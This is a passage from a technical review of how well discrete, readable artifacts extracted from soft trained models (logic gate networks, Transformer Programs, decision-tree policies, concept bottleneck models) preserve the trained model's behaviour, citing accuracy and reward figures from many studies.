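An and colleagues found that straight-through training doesn't make extra layers useful in deep logic gate networks, which suggests that the gap isn't the main obstacle to depth. They trained networks with 12,000 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10, using pass-through initialization and single gates in every forward pass. With random wiring, accuracy fell from 50.56% at 4 layers to 47.91% at 150, although there was no gap at any depth.

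They blame random wiring, because an early gate soon influences almost every output and receives conflicting gradients. If one output contributes +1 to a gate's gradient and another contributes −0.8, only 0.2 remains. In their design, each gate takes one input from the gate in the same position in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Each output then has its own chain of gates, so these conflicts cannot arise. With this design, accuracy rose from 53.59% at 4 layers to 56.50% at 150.

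*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* instead attributes the harm from depth to the 16 redundant weights per neuron. When An and colleagues reimplemented the paper's version with four numbers per neuron, accuracy fell from 50.22% at 4 layers to 22.72% at 150. They had no official code to work from and left out the random cropping and flipping of images used in the original experiments, so this result doesn't refute the original claim, but it does suggest that removing the redundancy is not enough under all training conditions.

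The successful deep circuits can do far less computation than their number of layers suggests. In the 100-layer networks that An and colleagues analyzed on CIFAR-10, 88.4% of the gates only passed along the value from the previous layer, and 11.4% combined it with a bit of the image. A typical chain of 100 gates therefore contains about 11 that combine two signals.

### Freezing gates during training

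Freezing gives the network a chance to adapt to rounding, because gates that are still soft can compensate for those that have become discrete. Gerlach compared several freezing schedules on four convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. His task-aware schedule uses the score that predicts how the loss will change if a neuron switches to its argmax gate. Every 1,000 steps it updates a running average of each neuron's score and freezes the neuron once the average has been negative for three updates in a row.

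The table shows test accuracy after all gates have become discrete. Freezing could begin after 400,000 of 600,000 training steps in the compact networks and after 25,000 of 200,000 in the TreeLogicNet networks.

| When gates become discrete | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% | 70.49% |
| All at once during training | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% | 71.15% |
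| One by one, by predicted effect on the loss | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% | 71.31% |
| One by one, once entropy is stable | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% | 70.95% |
| Layer by layer, once entropy is stable | 64.10% | 67.67% | 60.63% | 71.44% |
| In every forward pass (CAGE) | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% | 71.05% |

On Compact-S, freezing all gates at once and freezing each neuron at its own time gave nearly the same accuracy, and both beat rounding at the end by more than 1.5 points. In both approaches, the network runs with discrete gates for part of its training, and Gerlach concludes that adapting to discrete computation is an important source of the improvement. The timing of the freeze also made little difference, as freezing all gates after 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 steps gave accuracies between 66.17% and 66.41%.

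Two results in the table complicate this conclusion. CAGE uses discrete gates throughout training, but on Compact-S it did worse than rounding at the end, so training with discrete gates is not enough. The entropy-based schedule for single neurons also did slightly worse. It froze most of the deeper layers early but left many first-layer neurons soft, so much of the rounding still happened at the end.

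It is also unclear what a network can learn once all its gates are frozen, because a logic gate network has no ordinary weights and the wiring of the TreeLogicNet models is fixed from the start. If freezing is permanent, these models stopped changing after 25,000 steps, and their advantage might come from stopping before they overfit. The compact networks could still change their wiring, but with fixed wiring, freezing all the gates at once gave 66.12%, almost the same as when the wiring could change. Task-aware freezing is better evidence of adaptation because it leaves some gates free to respond to the frozen ones. With fixed wiring, it reached 65.93%, still 1.3 points above rounding at the end.

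### Training the soft and hard models together

Distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, is the only one of these remedies that directly trains the hard model to behave like the soft one. *S2HPruner* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to pruning, which removes parts of a neural network to save computation. The soft network multiplies each channel, a group of related features, by a number between 0 and 1. The hard network keeps only the channels whose numbers exceed a threshold. The two networks share weights, and both run at every training step. The soft network learns the task, while the hard network learns to match the soft network's output probabilities.

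The hard network has to do most of the imitating. Lin and colleagues use the mismatch between the networks to adjust the channel numbers and, through the hard network, the shared weights. They block the gradient that would change the weights to make the soft network more like the hard one. When they allowed that gradient, the hard network's accuracy fell from 79.77% to 65.55%. They explain that the hard network has less capacity, so the soft network loses its advantage as a teacher when it is made to resemble the hard one.

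These figures are for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with 15% of its original computation. The soft network was 80.14% accurate, a gap of 0.37 points from the hard network. A straight-through version, which trained the weights directly on the hard network's loss, reached 77.13%. Using the unpruned network as the teacher gave 77.78%, so the benefit doesn't come from imitation alone, and a teacher closer to the student seems to help.

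Lin and colleagues also tried training only the soft network for 500 passes through the data and adding the hard network afterward. The gap was 3.49 points after ten more passes and 0.33 after 250 more. The hard network then reached 79.49%, slightly less than with joint training from the start, and required 250 extra passes. Pruning leaves ordinary weights that can adjust to the discrete choices, so distillation might close less of the gap in a Boolean circuit.

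### Zero gap, different circuits

When Kim used straight-through training without noise, the discretization gap was exactly zero at every temperature, but accuracy on binary CIFAR-10 still ranged from 50.9% to 58.1%. The discrete optimality gap, unlike the discretization gap, can distinguish the best of these circuits from the worst. Since a circuit of the same form reached 58.1%, this gap was at least 7.2 points for the worst circuit.

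When an artifact replaces a model, a zero gap means that the reader sees the model whose loss was measured during training. SYMPOL provides the same assurance for decision trees. A zero gap establishes much less if the artifact describes another network.

A zero gap also does not show that the individual parts mean what they appear to mean. Without noise, about 11% of the gates in Kim's straight-through circuits were XOR or its negation, compared with 6% to 8% for the other training methods, which produced more gates that pass on or negate a single input. The number of XOR gates partly reflects how the gradients were estimated, so it is not reliable evidence about the structure of the images. In the circuits from *Mind the Gap*, the last layer contained many gates that always output 1. Each adds a constant vote for its class, but many of these votes cancel out because almost every class had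 several such gates.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of channels mattered by training pruned networks from scratch. The network with the channels their method selected reached 77.65%, while three networks with randomly selected channels reached 76.46%, 76.64% and 76.96%. The method's selection was better than chance, but it would be a mistake to read it as a list of the channels the task requires, since random selections did almost as well.

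## Do programs extracted from trained transformers behave like the trained model?

Source code is easier to read than a circuit with thousands of gates, but harder to find by gradient descent. In early attempts, training often stopped at a mixture of instructions that no rounding rule could turn into a working program, so the size of the discretization gap hardly mattered.

*TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compares gradient descent with older ways of searching for programs. A researcher describes a search problem once in the TerpreT language, then passes it to any of four methods. For gradient descent, each unknown instruction becomes a probability distribution over the possible instructions. Two of the other methods are constraint solvers, which search directly for an exact program, and the last is integer linear programming.

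The comparison covered twelve tasks, each defined by 5 to 16 examples of inputs and correct outputs. Sketch, one of the constraint solvers, found a correct program for all twelve within the four-hour limit. The other solver and integer linear programming each solved eight. Gradient descent solved five with standard settings and six after tuning, even though a task counted as solved if a single random start succeeded. On two small Boolean circuits, all 2,400 tuned runs failed, while a constraint solver solved each circuit in less than two seconds. With five times as much training, one of 2,400 runs succeeded on the first circuit and three on the second.

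Gaunt and colleagues use a simple puzzle to show how gradient descent gets stuck. Several bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and every bit must equal its neighbors, so the only solution is all zeros. In the soft version, each bit has a probability $\mu$ of being 1. Suppose training reaches a stretch with the probabilities 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0. Each bit at 0.5 has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, so its part of the loss is

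$$-\log(1-\mu) - \log \mu$$

which is lowest at $\mu = 0.5$. The bit therefore stays there. However one rounds the two undecided bits, a block of 1s remains, and it breaks the rule at both ends. Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of these traps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Without tuning, 53% of runs solved a ring of 8 bits, 14% solved one of 16, and none solved one of 32.

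Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more parts than the task required. In a search for a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, 36% of runs succeeded with two gates and two wires, and 60% with three of each. But spare parts make the resulting program longer and harder to read until someone removes them.

*Synthesizing Datalog Programs using Numerical Relaxation* (Si, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2019) relaxes logic programs instead. Its system, Difflog, starts with a list of candidate rules, such as "two people are of the same generation if they have a child together", and gives each rule a weight between 0 and 1. The value of a conclusion is the product of the weights of the rules that lead to it, or the largest such product if it can be reached in several ways. Difflog rounds by collecting the rules behind the desired conclusions, not by comparing weights. It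 then runs those rules as an ordinary logic program and returns the program only if it fits all the examples. For 33 of the 34 benchmark problems, at least one of 32 parallel runs found a program. Because of the final check, rounding cannot make a returned program fail on the examples, though the program can still be wrong on new inputs.

### Transformers that translate into Python

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits. Its attention heads copy information from one position to another, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, these parts add their outputs to the same vector, where the outputs overlap and are hard to tell apart. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict the network so that each part corresponds to a few lines of code.

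They divide the vector into named variables, which initially include the token at each position and the position itself. Each head and feed-forward layer then writes its output to its own new variable, so the outputs stay separate when later parts read them.

An attention head selects exactly one variable as its query, one as its key, and one as its value. Its predicate table assigns one key value to each query value. At each position, the head looks up its query value in the table, finds the closest position with the matching key, and copies the value variable from that position. If nothing matches, it reads the first token.

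In one of Friedman and colleagues' tasks, the input alternates between letters and numbers, and the model must recall which number followed a letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The trained program uses two attention heads. The first has a table that matches each position with the one before it, so it copies the previous token to each position. The second matches the letter "a" with any position whose previous token was "a", so at the last position it copies the 1.

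Other heads count matches instead of copying a value, and each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table with two input variables. The last step is a classifier that adds up a score for each possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. Its weights remain decimal numbers.

If a head can choose between two variables for each of its three reads, and each variable has eight values, that head alone has $2^3 \times 8^8$, or about 134 million, possible settings. Friedman and colleagues therefore give every choice a probability distribution and train with Gumbel-softmax samples, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, they use argmax to fix each variable choice and each row of each table, and a translator writes the result as Python.

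As in SNAS, the training loss only approximates the sampled objective, because each Gumbel-softmax sample is still a blend at high temperatures. Without the noise, a head that scores one variable 2 points higher than another reads them in proportions of about 66 to 34 at a temperature of 3, a blend that no Python program of this form contains.

### Which model the program is identical to

Friedman and colleagues call the Python program "functionally identical" to the transformer. This is correct for the hard model, because the translator lists each table's output for every possible input and approximates nothing. That exactness does not cover the earlier step, in which ordinary argmax rounding turns the soft model into the hard one. The code therefore shows how the hard model works, but whether the soft model gave the same answers has to be checked empirically.

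The claim also doesn't imply that training finds the best available program. Friedman and colleagues could write a correct program for reversing a sequence of up to 16 tokens using two layers and one attention head per layer, but a model trained from random starting values got only about 24% of tokens right. When they set the attention heads to the correct solution and trained only the feed-forward layer from random values, accuracy was 94% to 95%. When they trained only the second head's predicate table from random values, accuracy was between 19% and 40%.

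A perfect program exists, so the discrete optimality gap for the randomly initialized models is about 76 percentage points. As in the TerpreT experiments, gradient descent did not find a suitable program even though one existed.

### Accuracy lost on the way to a program

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven algorithmic tasks and reported the share of individual tokens that were correct, which was above 99% on five of the tasks. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models of the same kind on nine tasks and also counted how often the complete answer was right, which is a much stricter measure. On addition, their best baseline model got 75.12% of the tokens right but only 2.73% of the complete answers.

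Better training examples and larger models raised accuracy on addition considerably, but the improvement did not fully carry over to the extracted code. Lee and colleagues found that after 71 passes through the training data, one of these models scored 90.50% on complete answers as a soft transformer, while its extracted program scored 14.16%. Training continued to 500 passes as the temperature fell, and the run ended at 56.12%.

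The first two figures use slightly different scoring rules. The soft score requires both the digits of the answer and the filler tokens after them to be correct, whereas the program's score requires only the digits. The program's rule is more lenient, so the difference in rules cannot explain why the program scored 76 points lower.

Still, few people would extract a program so early in training. If the temperature fell at the usual steady rate over the 500 passes, it was still about 1.3 at pass 71. At that temperature, a head that prefers one variable to another by a score of 2 mixes them in proportions of about 82 to 18. This model had 96 attention heads, most of them reading the outputs of other heads, so small blends could add up over four layers. The 76-point drop is mainly a reason not to stop when the soft score peaks, and is weak evidence about the gap that remains after full annealing.

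The decline from 90.50% to 56.12% is more relevant to normal use, although it is not strictly a discretization gap because the model kept training between the two measurements. Continued training produced a much better program than immediate extraction, but the final model still fell far short of the best soft one. A high soft score also did not reliably predict the final result, since the best final score in this set of runs, 69.60%, came from a different run than the highest soft peak.

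Lee and colleagues found more variation on a task they call double histogram. For each value in a list, the model must output how many distinct values occur equally often. In the list 1, 5, 1, 2, the values 5 and 2 both occur once, so the answer is 1, 2, 1, 2. Five runs with different random starts all exceeded 99.89% while soft. The programs at the end of annealing scored as follows:

| Run | Highest soft accuracy | Accuracy of the final program |
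|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.89% | 32.01% |
| 2 | above 99.89% | 92.10% |
| 3 | above 99.89% | 77.28% |
| 4 | above 99.89% | 96.90% |
| 5 | above 99.89% | 100.00% |

A researcher could not have predicted the first run's loss of accuracy from the soft scores. The fifth run shows that the architecture can represent a program that solves the task on the test set, so the other four lost accuracy because of how training went. Lee and colleagues suggest that as the weights concentrate on single variables, later parts of the network receive different information from what they learned to use.

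*Weights to Code* (2026) describes a similar order of events in another architecture, the Discrete Transformer. The paper tracks the hard model's loss minus the soft model's during annealing. The soft model learns the task first, and its structure becomes discrete later. The paper considers this delay useful because it gives the model time to explore. The same delay would explain why a soft model in Lee and colleagues' runs can be almost perfect while many of its choices are not yet discrete.

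Changing the temperature schedule did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues tried three cycles of cooling on a frequency-ranking task, and average token accuracy was 55.38%, compared with 81.78% for the ordinary schedule. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so the schedule may not explain the whole gap. On addition, a penalty on undecided weights, combined with longer training and more data, improved the two weakest runs but made the strongest one worse.

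### Correct counts that lead to a wrong answer

Readers can misunderstand a program even when it runs in place of the soft model. In the frequency-ranking task, the model must list the distinct values of a sequence from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program that Lee and colleagues examined returned 4, 4, 1.

They traced the mistake in the second position. One attention head correctly counts four occurrences of 4. The classifier then multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the results to the other scores.

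| Part of the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 (returned) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have been slightly ahead. Each occurrence of 4 lowers the score of answer 3 by about 2.15 but the score of answer 4 by only 0.36, so the correct count reverses the order. The Python function for this head looks like a sensible step in ranking values by frequency, and a reader who checked only this function would find no error. The weights that cause the mistake are in a separate table.

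Lee and colleagues retrained the model on a larger dataset that contained more ties. The new program returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input. A head in the same place now correctly counted two 3s, but its count lowered the score of answer 3 by 8.13 and raised that of answer 1 by 2.14. Answer 1 beat answer 4 by less than 0.005, so their totals would appear tied if rounded to two decimals.

This tracing explains how the program reached one answer, but not how it works in general. The two programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and each contains 96 heads and feed-forward layers. A count can affect the answer both directly and through lookup tables in later layers, so subtracting its direct contribution does not show what would happen without the head. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program.

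They also don't show that rounding caused these particular mistakes, since the soft model could contain the same badly chosen weights. Checking this would require tracing the soft model on the same input, which its blended variables would make harder. The reported scores can also be mistaken for scores of the extracted code. Lee and colleagues report that, after retraining, 57.60% of complete answers for frequency ranking are correct. As they state in an appendix, this is a soft score, while the code they trace comes from the final Python program. The rest of their paper warns against treating the soft model's results as a description of the code.

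Friedman and colleagues are also cautious about readability, and suggest reading a program for a more complex task as a collection of separate features instead of one algorithm. Their sorting program, which is over 99% accurate and about 300 lines long, has a head that searches for a 1 or a 4. If it finds a 1, it makes 1 more likely near the start of the output, and if it finds a 4, it makes 4 more likely further along. Reading the code therefore shows that the model relies partly on rules of thumb, which its accuracy alone would not show. But even this much insight depends on the program being fairly small. The best program for checking whether brackets are balanced had 9,975 lines before automatic simplification and 892 after.

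Readability also doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. One of Lee and colleagues' programs scored perfectly on sampled tests but failed on another permitted input.

### Running the soft program instead

In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) avoid the loss from rounding by running the program without rounding it. Their system learns its own programming language, whose 512 tokens have no meaning at the start of training. One network reads a few input-output examples and writes a short program in these tokens. A second network, the interpreter, then applies the program to a new input, one token at a time.

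Each position in the program holds a mixture of all 512 tokens. For a new task, the system improves its first guess by gradient descent, usually from 1,024 starting points, until the program fits the examples. It could then choose a single token for each position, but Macfarlane and colleagues run the program with its mixtures intact, because rounding might make it differ from the program they optimized.

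After training on tasks that shift a list left by one to five places, the system could use gradient descent search to shift lists by six to ten places with 99% accuracy. Without the search, accuracy on these longer shifts was zero. On a test that combined operations the system had seen only separately during training, the search raised accuracy from 17% to 91%.

The system still depends on training that is close to discrete. Macfarlane and colleagues ran ablation tests that removed one component at a time. The full система averaged 97% accuracy on new kinds of tasks. Accuracy fell to 5% without Gumbel noise in the interpreter and to 76% without it in the network that writes the program. The speed of annealing also mattered. In training runs of 100,000 steps, lowering the temperature over the first 1,000 steps gave zero accuracy even on familiar shifts. Lowering it over 5,000 steps gave 41%,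 and every schedule of 10,000 steps or more gave 100%.

Macfarlane and colleagues also present the learned programs as readable sequences of tokens. Token 231 seems to mean "shift by one" and token 476 "shift by two". The system represents a shift of three as three 231s, and a shift of eight as four 231s and two 476s. Both sequences add up to the correct shift, even though a shift of eight was longer than any in training. This would be unlikely if the tokens had little to do with what the soft program computes.

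However, the interpreter receives a weighted average of token representations, not just the listed tokens. The final temperature is 0.5, well above the 0.01 that Friedman and colleagues use. Without noise, a token that scores 5 higher than each of the other 511 holds about 98% of the weight at this temperature. If its lead is only 3, it holds 44%, and more than half of the interpreter's input comes from tokens that a reader never sees. The 99% accuracy was measured with these mixtures, so it doesn't establish that the listed tokens would produce the same shifts on their own.

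In a Transformer Program, the Python code defines what every head does, even if the head's purpose is unclear. The number 231 doesn't define the computation it triggers, which takes place inside a neural network, and Macfarlane and colleagues inferred the number's meaning from the tasks in which it appears. Keeping the soft program preserves the performance that gradient descent achieved, but the readable sequence then describes the running system instead of replacing it. The accuracy of that description has to be tested, for example by running the single tokens through the interpreter and comparing the outputs.

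## Do decision trees obtained from soft policies keep the policy's behavior?

A decision tree can choose an agent's actions through a few yes-or-no tests on its current state, such as the position and speed of a cart. The agent performs the action at the leaf it reaches. Reinforcement learning can train a soft version of such a tree by gradient descent, but rounding the soft tests to yes-or-no tests has sometimes turned a tree that performed perfectly into one that fails almost at once.

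### From a weighted sum to a single test

Each node of a soft decision tree weighs all the features of the state and turns the sum into a probability of going left:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(w^\top x - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of features, $w$ their weights and $b$ a threshold, while $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The input goes partly down both branches. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The tree's output is the average of the leaves' action probabilities, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

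*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) rounds a differentiable decision tree in three ways at once. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight and replaces its smooth curve with a hard threshold, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action. *CDT* (2020) uses the same rule for nodes by default, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still picks the feature this way.

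Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, work through a soft node with weights 2 and 1, $b = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. For the input (2, 3), the weighted sum minus $b$ is $4 + 3 - 1 = 6$, so the node sends nearly all of the input left. Rounding keeps only the first feature, and the test becomes $2x_1 > 1$, or $x_1 > 0.5$. This input still goes left, but others change sides. The soft node sends 88% of (0, 3) left, while the rounded node sends all of it right. For (1, −2), the share sent left rises from 27% to 100% after rounding.

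If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the rounded test sends one input in eight down the branch to which the soft node assigns the lower probability. If all seven tests along a path in a tree of depth 7 did this at the same rate and independently, only 39% of inputs would follow the soft tree's more probable branch at every node.

Which feature rounding keeps can depend on units. Measuring a distance in centimeters instead of meters makes the numbers 100 times larger, so an equivalent soft node needs a weight 100 times smaller, and rounding may then discard that feature.

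### Three routes to a readable tree

Instead of rounding a soft tree, researchers can train an ordinary neural network, record the states it is given and the actions it outputs, and fit a tree to these pairs with a standard algorithm. This method uses no relaxation, but it still converts the trained policy into a tree.

A third approach is to train the hard tree directly. GradTree, a method for learning ordinary decision trees by gradient descent, stores a score and a threshold for every feature at every node. To compute an output, each node uses only its highest-scoring feature and sends the input down exactly one branch. Straight-through gradients update the scores and thresholds. SYMPOL uses GradTree inside PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO also uses an estimate of future reward, which a separate neural network provides. That network doesn't have to be interpretable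 because the agent doesn't need it after training.

### Rewards before and after conversion

Marton and colleagues compared the three routes on five control tasks. They trained each method five times, for a million steps each time, and tested each run on five episodes. The imitation trees learned from 25 recorded episodes, or about 12,500 state-action pairs.

The first number in the table is the validation reward of the model optimized during training, and the second is the test reward of the model the agent finally used. Higher is better on every task. The effect size is Cohen's d, which divides the drop in reward by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

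| Task | Rounded soft tree | Imitation, depth 5 | Imitation, depth 8 | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 128 | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | −89 → −205 | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −79 → −80 | −71 → −72 |
| LunarLander | −91 → −221 | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −9 → −57 | 256 → 241 |
| MountainCar | −4 → −10 | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | 87 → 94 | 95 → 95 |
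| Pendulum | −295 → −1343 | −169 → −1251 | −169 → −854 | −305 → −323 | −169 → −191 |
| Average effect size | 3.13 | 3.45 | 2.53 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Average nodes in tree | 16.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 50.5 | – |

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes these results, defines information loss as the discrepancy between the trained and the applied policy. SYMPOL has none by this definition, so its 48-point drop on LunarLander must come from something else, probably from tuning the settings on validation reward and from chance. Drops of that size in the other columns are therefore weak evidence of information loss, but most of the large drops there are far bigger than 48 points.

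The effect sizes are harder to interpret than the rewards. On LunarLander, the deeper imitation tree lost less reward than the shallower one but had a larger effect size (8.2 versus 4.8), presumably because its scores varied less. SYMPOL's average effect size is close to zero partly because an improvement on MountainCar cancels small drops elsewhere.

The differences were smaller on five grid-world tasks, where an agent has to find a goal or avoid lava. SYMPOL scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on all five. The deeper imitation trees did about as well on three tasks and worse on the other two, while rounded soft trees scored between 0.26 and 0.93.

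When the tree is the policy, a reader can find flaws in the policy by reading the tree. In DistShift, one of these tasks, the goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and SYMPOL solved the task consistently. But its tree contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from the tree's rules. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree tested for the goal and the agent succeeded. Neural policies also failed on the changed layouts, but SYMPOL's tree cannot show whether they had learned the same wall-following rule.

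### Small errors and unfamiliar states

Unlike a classifier's mistake on one image, a policy's mistake affects the next input, so the agent may drift into states that the original policy never met. If a tree departs from the original policy on 1% of steps, independently at each step, it completes only 0.7% of 500-step episodes without a departure. Many departures do no harm, but a tree fitted to the original policy's recorded episodes has no examples of how to recover from the harmful ones. The tree can therefore agree closely with the original policy on the states that policy visits and still earn a low reward.

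The imitation method DAgger addresses this by letting the tree act, recording what the neural network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and refitting the tree with these examples added. Paleja and colleagues compared DAgger with plain imitation on six control tasks. DAgger raised the reward from 155 to 777 for balancing a pendulum, from −286 to 185 for landing a spacecraft, and from −359 to 395 for keeping a car in its lane. The DAgger trees were also smaller on every task, so a lack of leaves doesn't explain the failures of plain imitation. Plain imitation did slightly better on one traffic task, where a single car has to smooth the flow around a ring road.

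Marton and colleagues found less benefit from VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce the return most. At depth 8 it scored −169 on LunarLander, slightly worse than plain imitation. They could not run VIPER on Pendulum, where imitation lost the most, because it doesn't handle continuous actions. DAgger does, so their comparison may understate what imitation can achieve there. *DiPRL* reports that VIPER trees scored 164 on LunarLander, against 283 for the network they imitated. The results of imitation evidently depend heavily on how it is done.

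An imitation tree can also outscore its teacher. On a ring road with several lanes, Paleja and colleagues' DAgger trees averaged 1,249, while the neural networks averaged 1,012. The networks' scores varied widely between runs, so the trees may have copied the better ones. Otherwise, the trees drove better than the networks and so did not accurately represent the networks' behavior.

### When rounding loses little

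When Silva and colleagues rounded their best soft tree for CartPole, its reward fell only from 500 to 499.5. On a wildfire-tracking task the reward fell only from −32.0 to −36.4, but on LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. The CartPole result is far better than the reward of 128 in Marton and colleagues' comparison. Tree size may partly explain the difference, since Silva and colleagues used at most 32 leaves, while Marton and colleagues' soft trees for CartPole had depth 7, or 128 leaves.

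Even a small tree can lose the soft policy's behavior when it is rounded. For the pendulum task, Paleja and colleagues trained a soft tree with two leaves and therefore only one test. It earned the full reward of 1,000 before rounding and 5 afterward. Rounding also lowered the average reward on their other five tasks.

Keeping all the features at each node avoids one source of error and produces an oblique tree, with tests such as $2x_1 + x_2 > 1$. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, use such trees to plan bridge maintenance. They first tested the conversion on an artificial classification problem with two features and four classes. At a fixed temperature of 1, rounding lowered accuracy from 90.35% to 83.10%. When they annealed the temperature from 1 to 0.01, rounding lowered accuracy from 91.85% to 91.80%,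 a net change of one example in a test set of 2,000.

Annealing also gave a better soft tree than training at 0.01 throughout, which reached 77.55%. But this was a classification task, so errors could not compound. Each tree had 63 tests before pruning, and an oblique test is harder to read than a threshold on one feature, especially when there are many features.

Rounding a soft policy can greatly reduce its reward in control tasks, even when its tests are oblique. The policies in *DiPRL* are nested if-else statements whose conditions use a weighted combination of all the features. With an earlier method that rounds after training, the reward fell from 250 to −849 on a task where a simulated robot runs over hurdles, and from 363 to −506 on a maze. Further training after rounding recovered only part of the lost reward.

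DiPRL instead penalizes the entropy $H$ of the probabilities over program paths during training. The most probable path has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so extraction deletes at most $1 - e^{-H}$ of the probability, which is no more than $H$. An entropy of 0.01 therefore limits the deleted probability to 1%. The final conversion also replaces the smooth conditions with hard thresholds, and the bound does not cover that change. DiPRL's programs earned 724 on the hurdles and 220 on the maze. The maze result is much better than the result of rounding after training, but below the 363 earned by the earlier method's soft program.

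### The price of training a hard tree

Changing the test at the root of a hard tree sends many states at once into branches whose tests were fitted to other states. Marton and colleagues counter this instability by collecting more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increasing the batch size at the same rate. SYMPOL's average score across the control tasks was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.60 without the growth in experience and to 0.37 without the growth in batch size. On MountainCar, removing the batch growth lowered the reward from 94 to −1,819.

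Marton also notes that the gradients can show whether a node's current feature is suitable but not which feature should replace it, so the search relies partly on trial and error. Trees deeper than about ten levels are hard to train because the number of nodes doubles with each level. In tests on tabular data, ensembles of these trees scored 0.79 on average with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and 0.46 with plain gradient descent.

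A hard tree without information loss can still be a poor policy. On LunarLander, SYMPOL scores −57, almost 300 points below the neural network. The limits of a small tree with one feature per test may explain some of that difference, but not all of it. The VIPER trees that scored 164 in DiPRL's experiments had a depth of at most 6, so they would fit within SYMPOL's depth of 7. If the two versions of the task are equivalent, SYMPOL's discrete optimality gap is at least 220 points. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding an optimal tree policy is generally NP-hard.

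Results for other directly trained trees vary widely. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) describes DTSemNet, which learns hard oblique trees without straight-through gradients at the trees' tests. In DiPRL's comparison, an earlier version of this approach with default settings scored 258 on LunarLander but 0 on a task that requires finding a key and opening a door. Paleja and colleagues' directly trained trees matched a large neural network at landing a spacecraft, scoring 300.5 against the network's 298.5. These trees had eight leaves, but each leaf set the engines using a weighted formula of all eight features. Trees with a fixed action at each leaf are easier to read, but the best of them had 32 leaves and scored 192.

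## Can a soft solution carry information that its readable version omits?

Some artifacts only describe a soft model that stays in use, unlike a hard tree that controls an agent directly. Many different soft solutions round to the same description, so the model can respond to differences that the description omits. This happens in image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts and in language models that use trained prompts.

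### A score that reveals the class

In a concept bottleneck model, one network gives each concept on a list, such as "has wings", a score between 0 and 1, and a second network predicts the label from these scores alone. People can then follow the decision, for example that a bird is a parrot because it has a pointed beak and red plumage. The soft version passes the scores to the second network unchanged, while the hard version first rounds each score to yes or no.

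Suppose a model has to tell eagles from penguins, and "has wings" always scores 0.9 for eagles and 0.6 for penguins, perhaps because a penguin's wings are harder to recognize. Both scores round to "yes", so a reader learns only that the bird has wings, which is true of both classes. But the second network, which receives the unrounded scores, can separate the two classes perfectly with a threshold of 0.75.

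Researchers call this leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the information that the soft concepts $\hat{c}$ give about the label $y$ when the hard concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. If eagles and penguins are equally common, knowing that the bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty. The soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. If a tenth of the birds in each class got the other class's score, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

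### Irrelevant concepts, accurate labels

Leakage can occur even when the two networks train separately, so the first cannot learn to encode extra information for the second. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the concept network first, without the final labels. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. The correct answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. The second network should have been right about 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

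A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Images that all count as "no" can therefore have different scores, and these differences reflect what the images look like.

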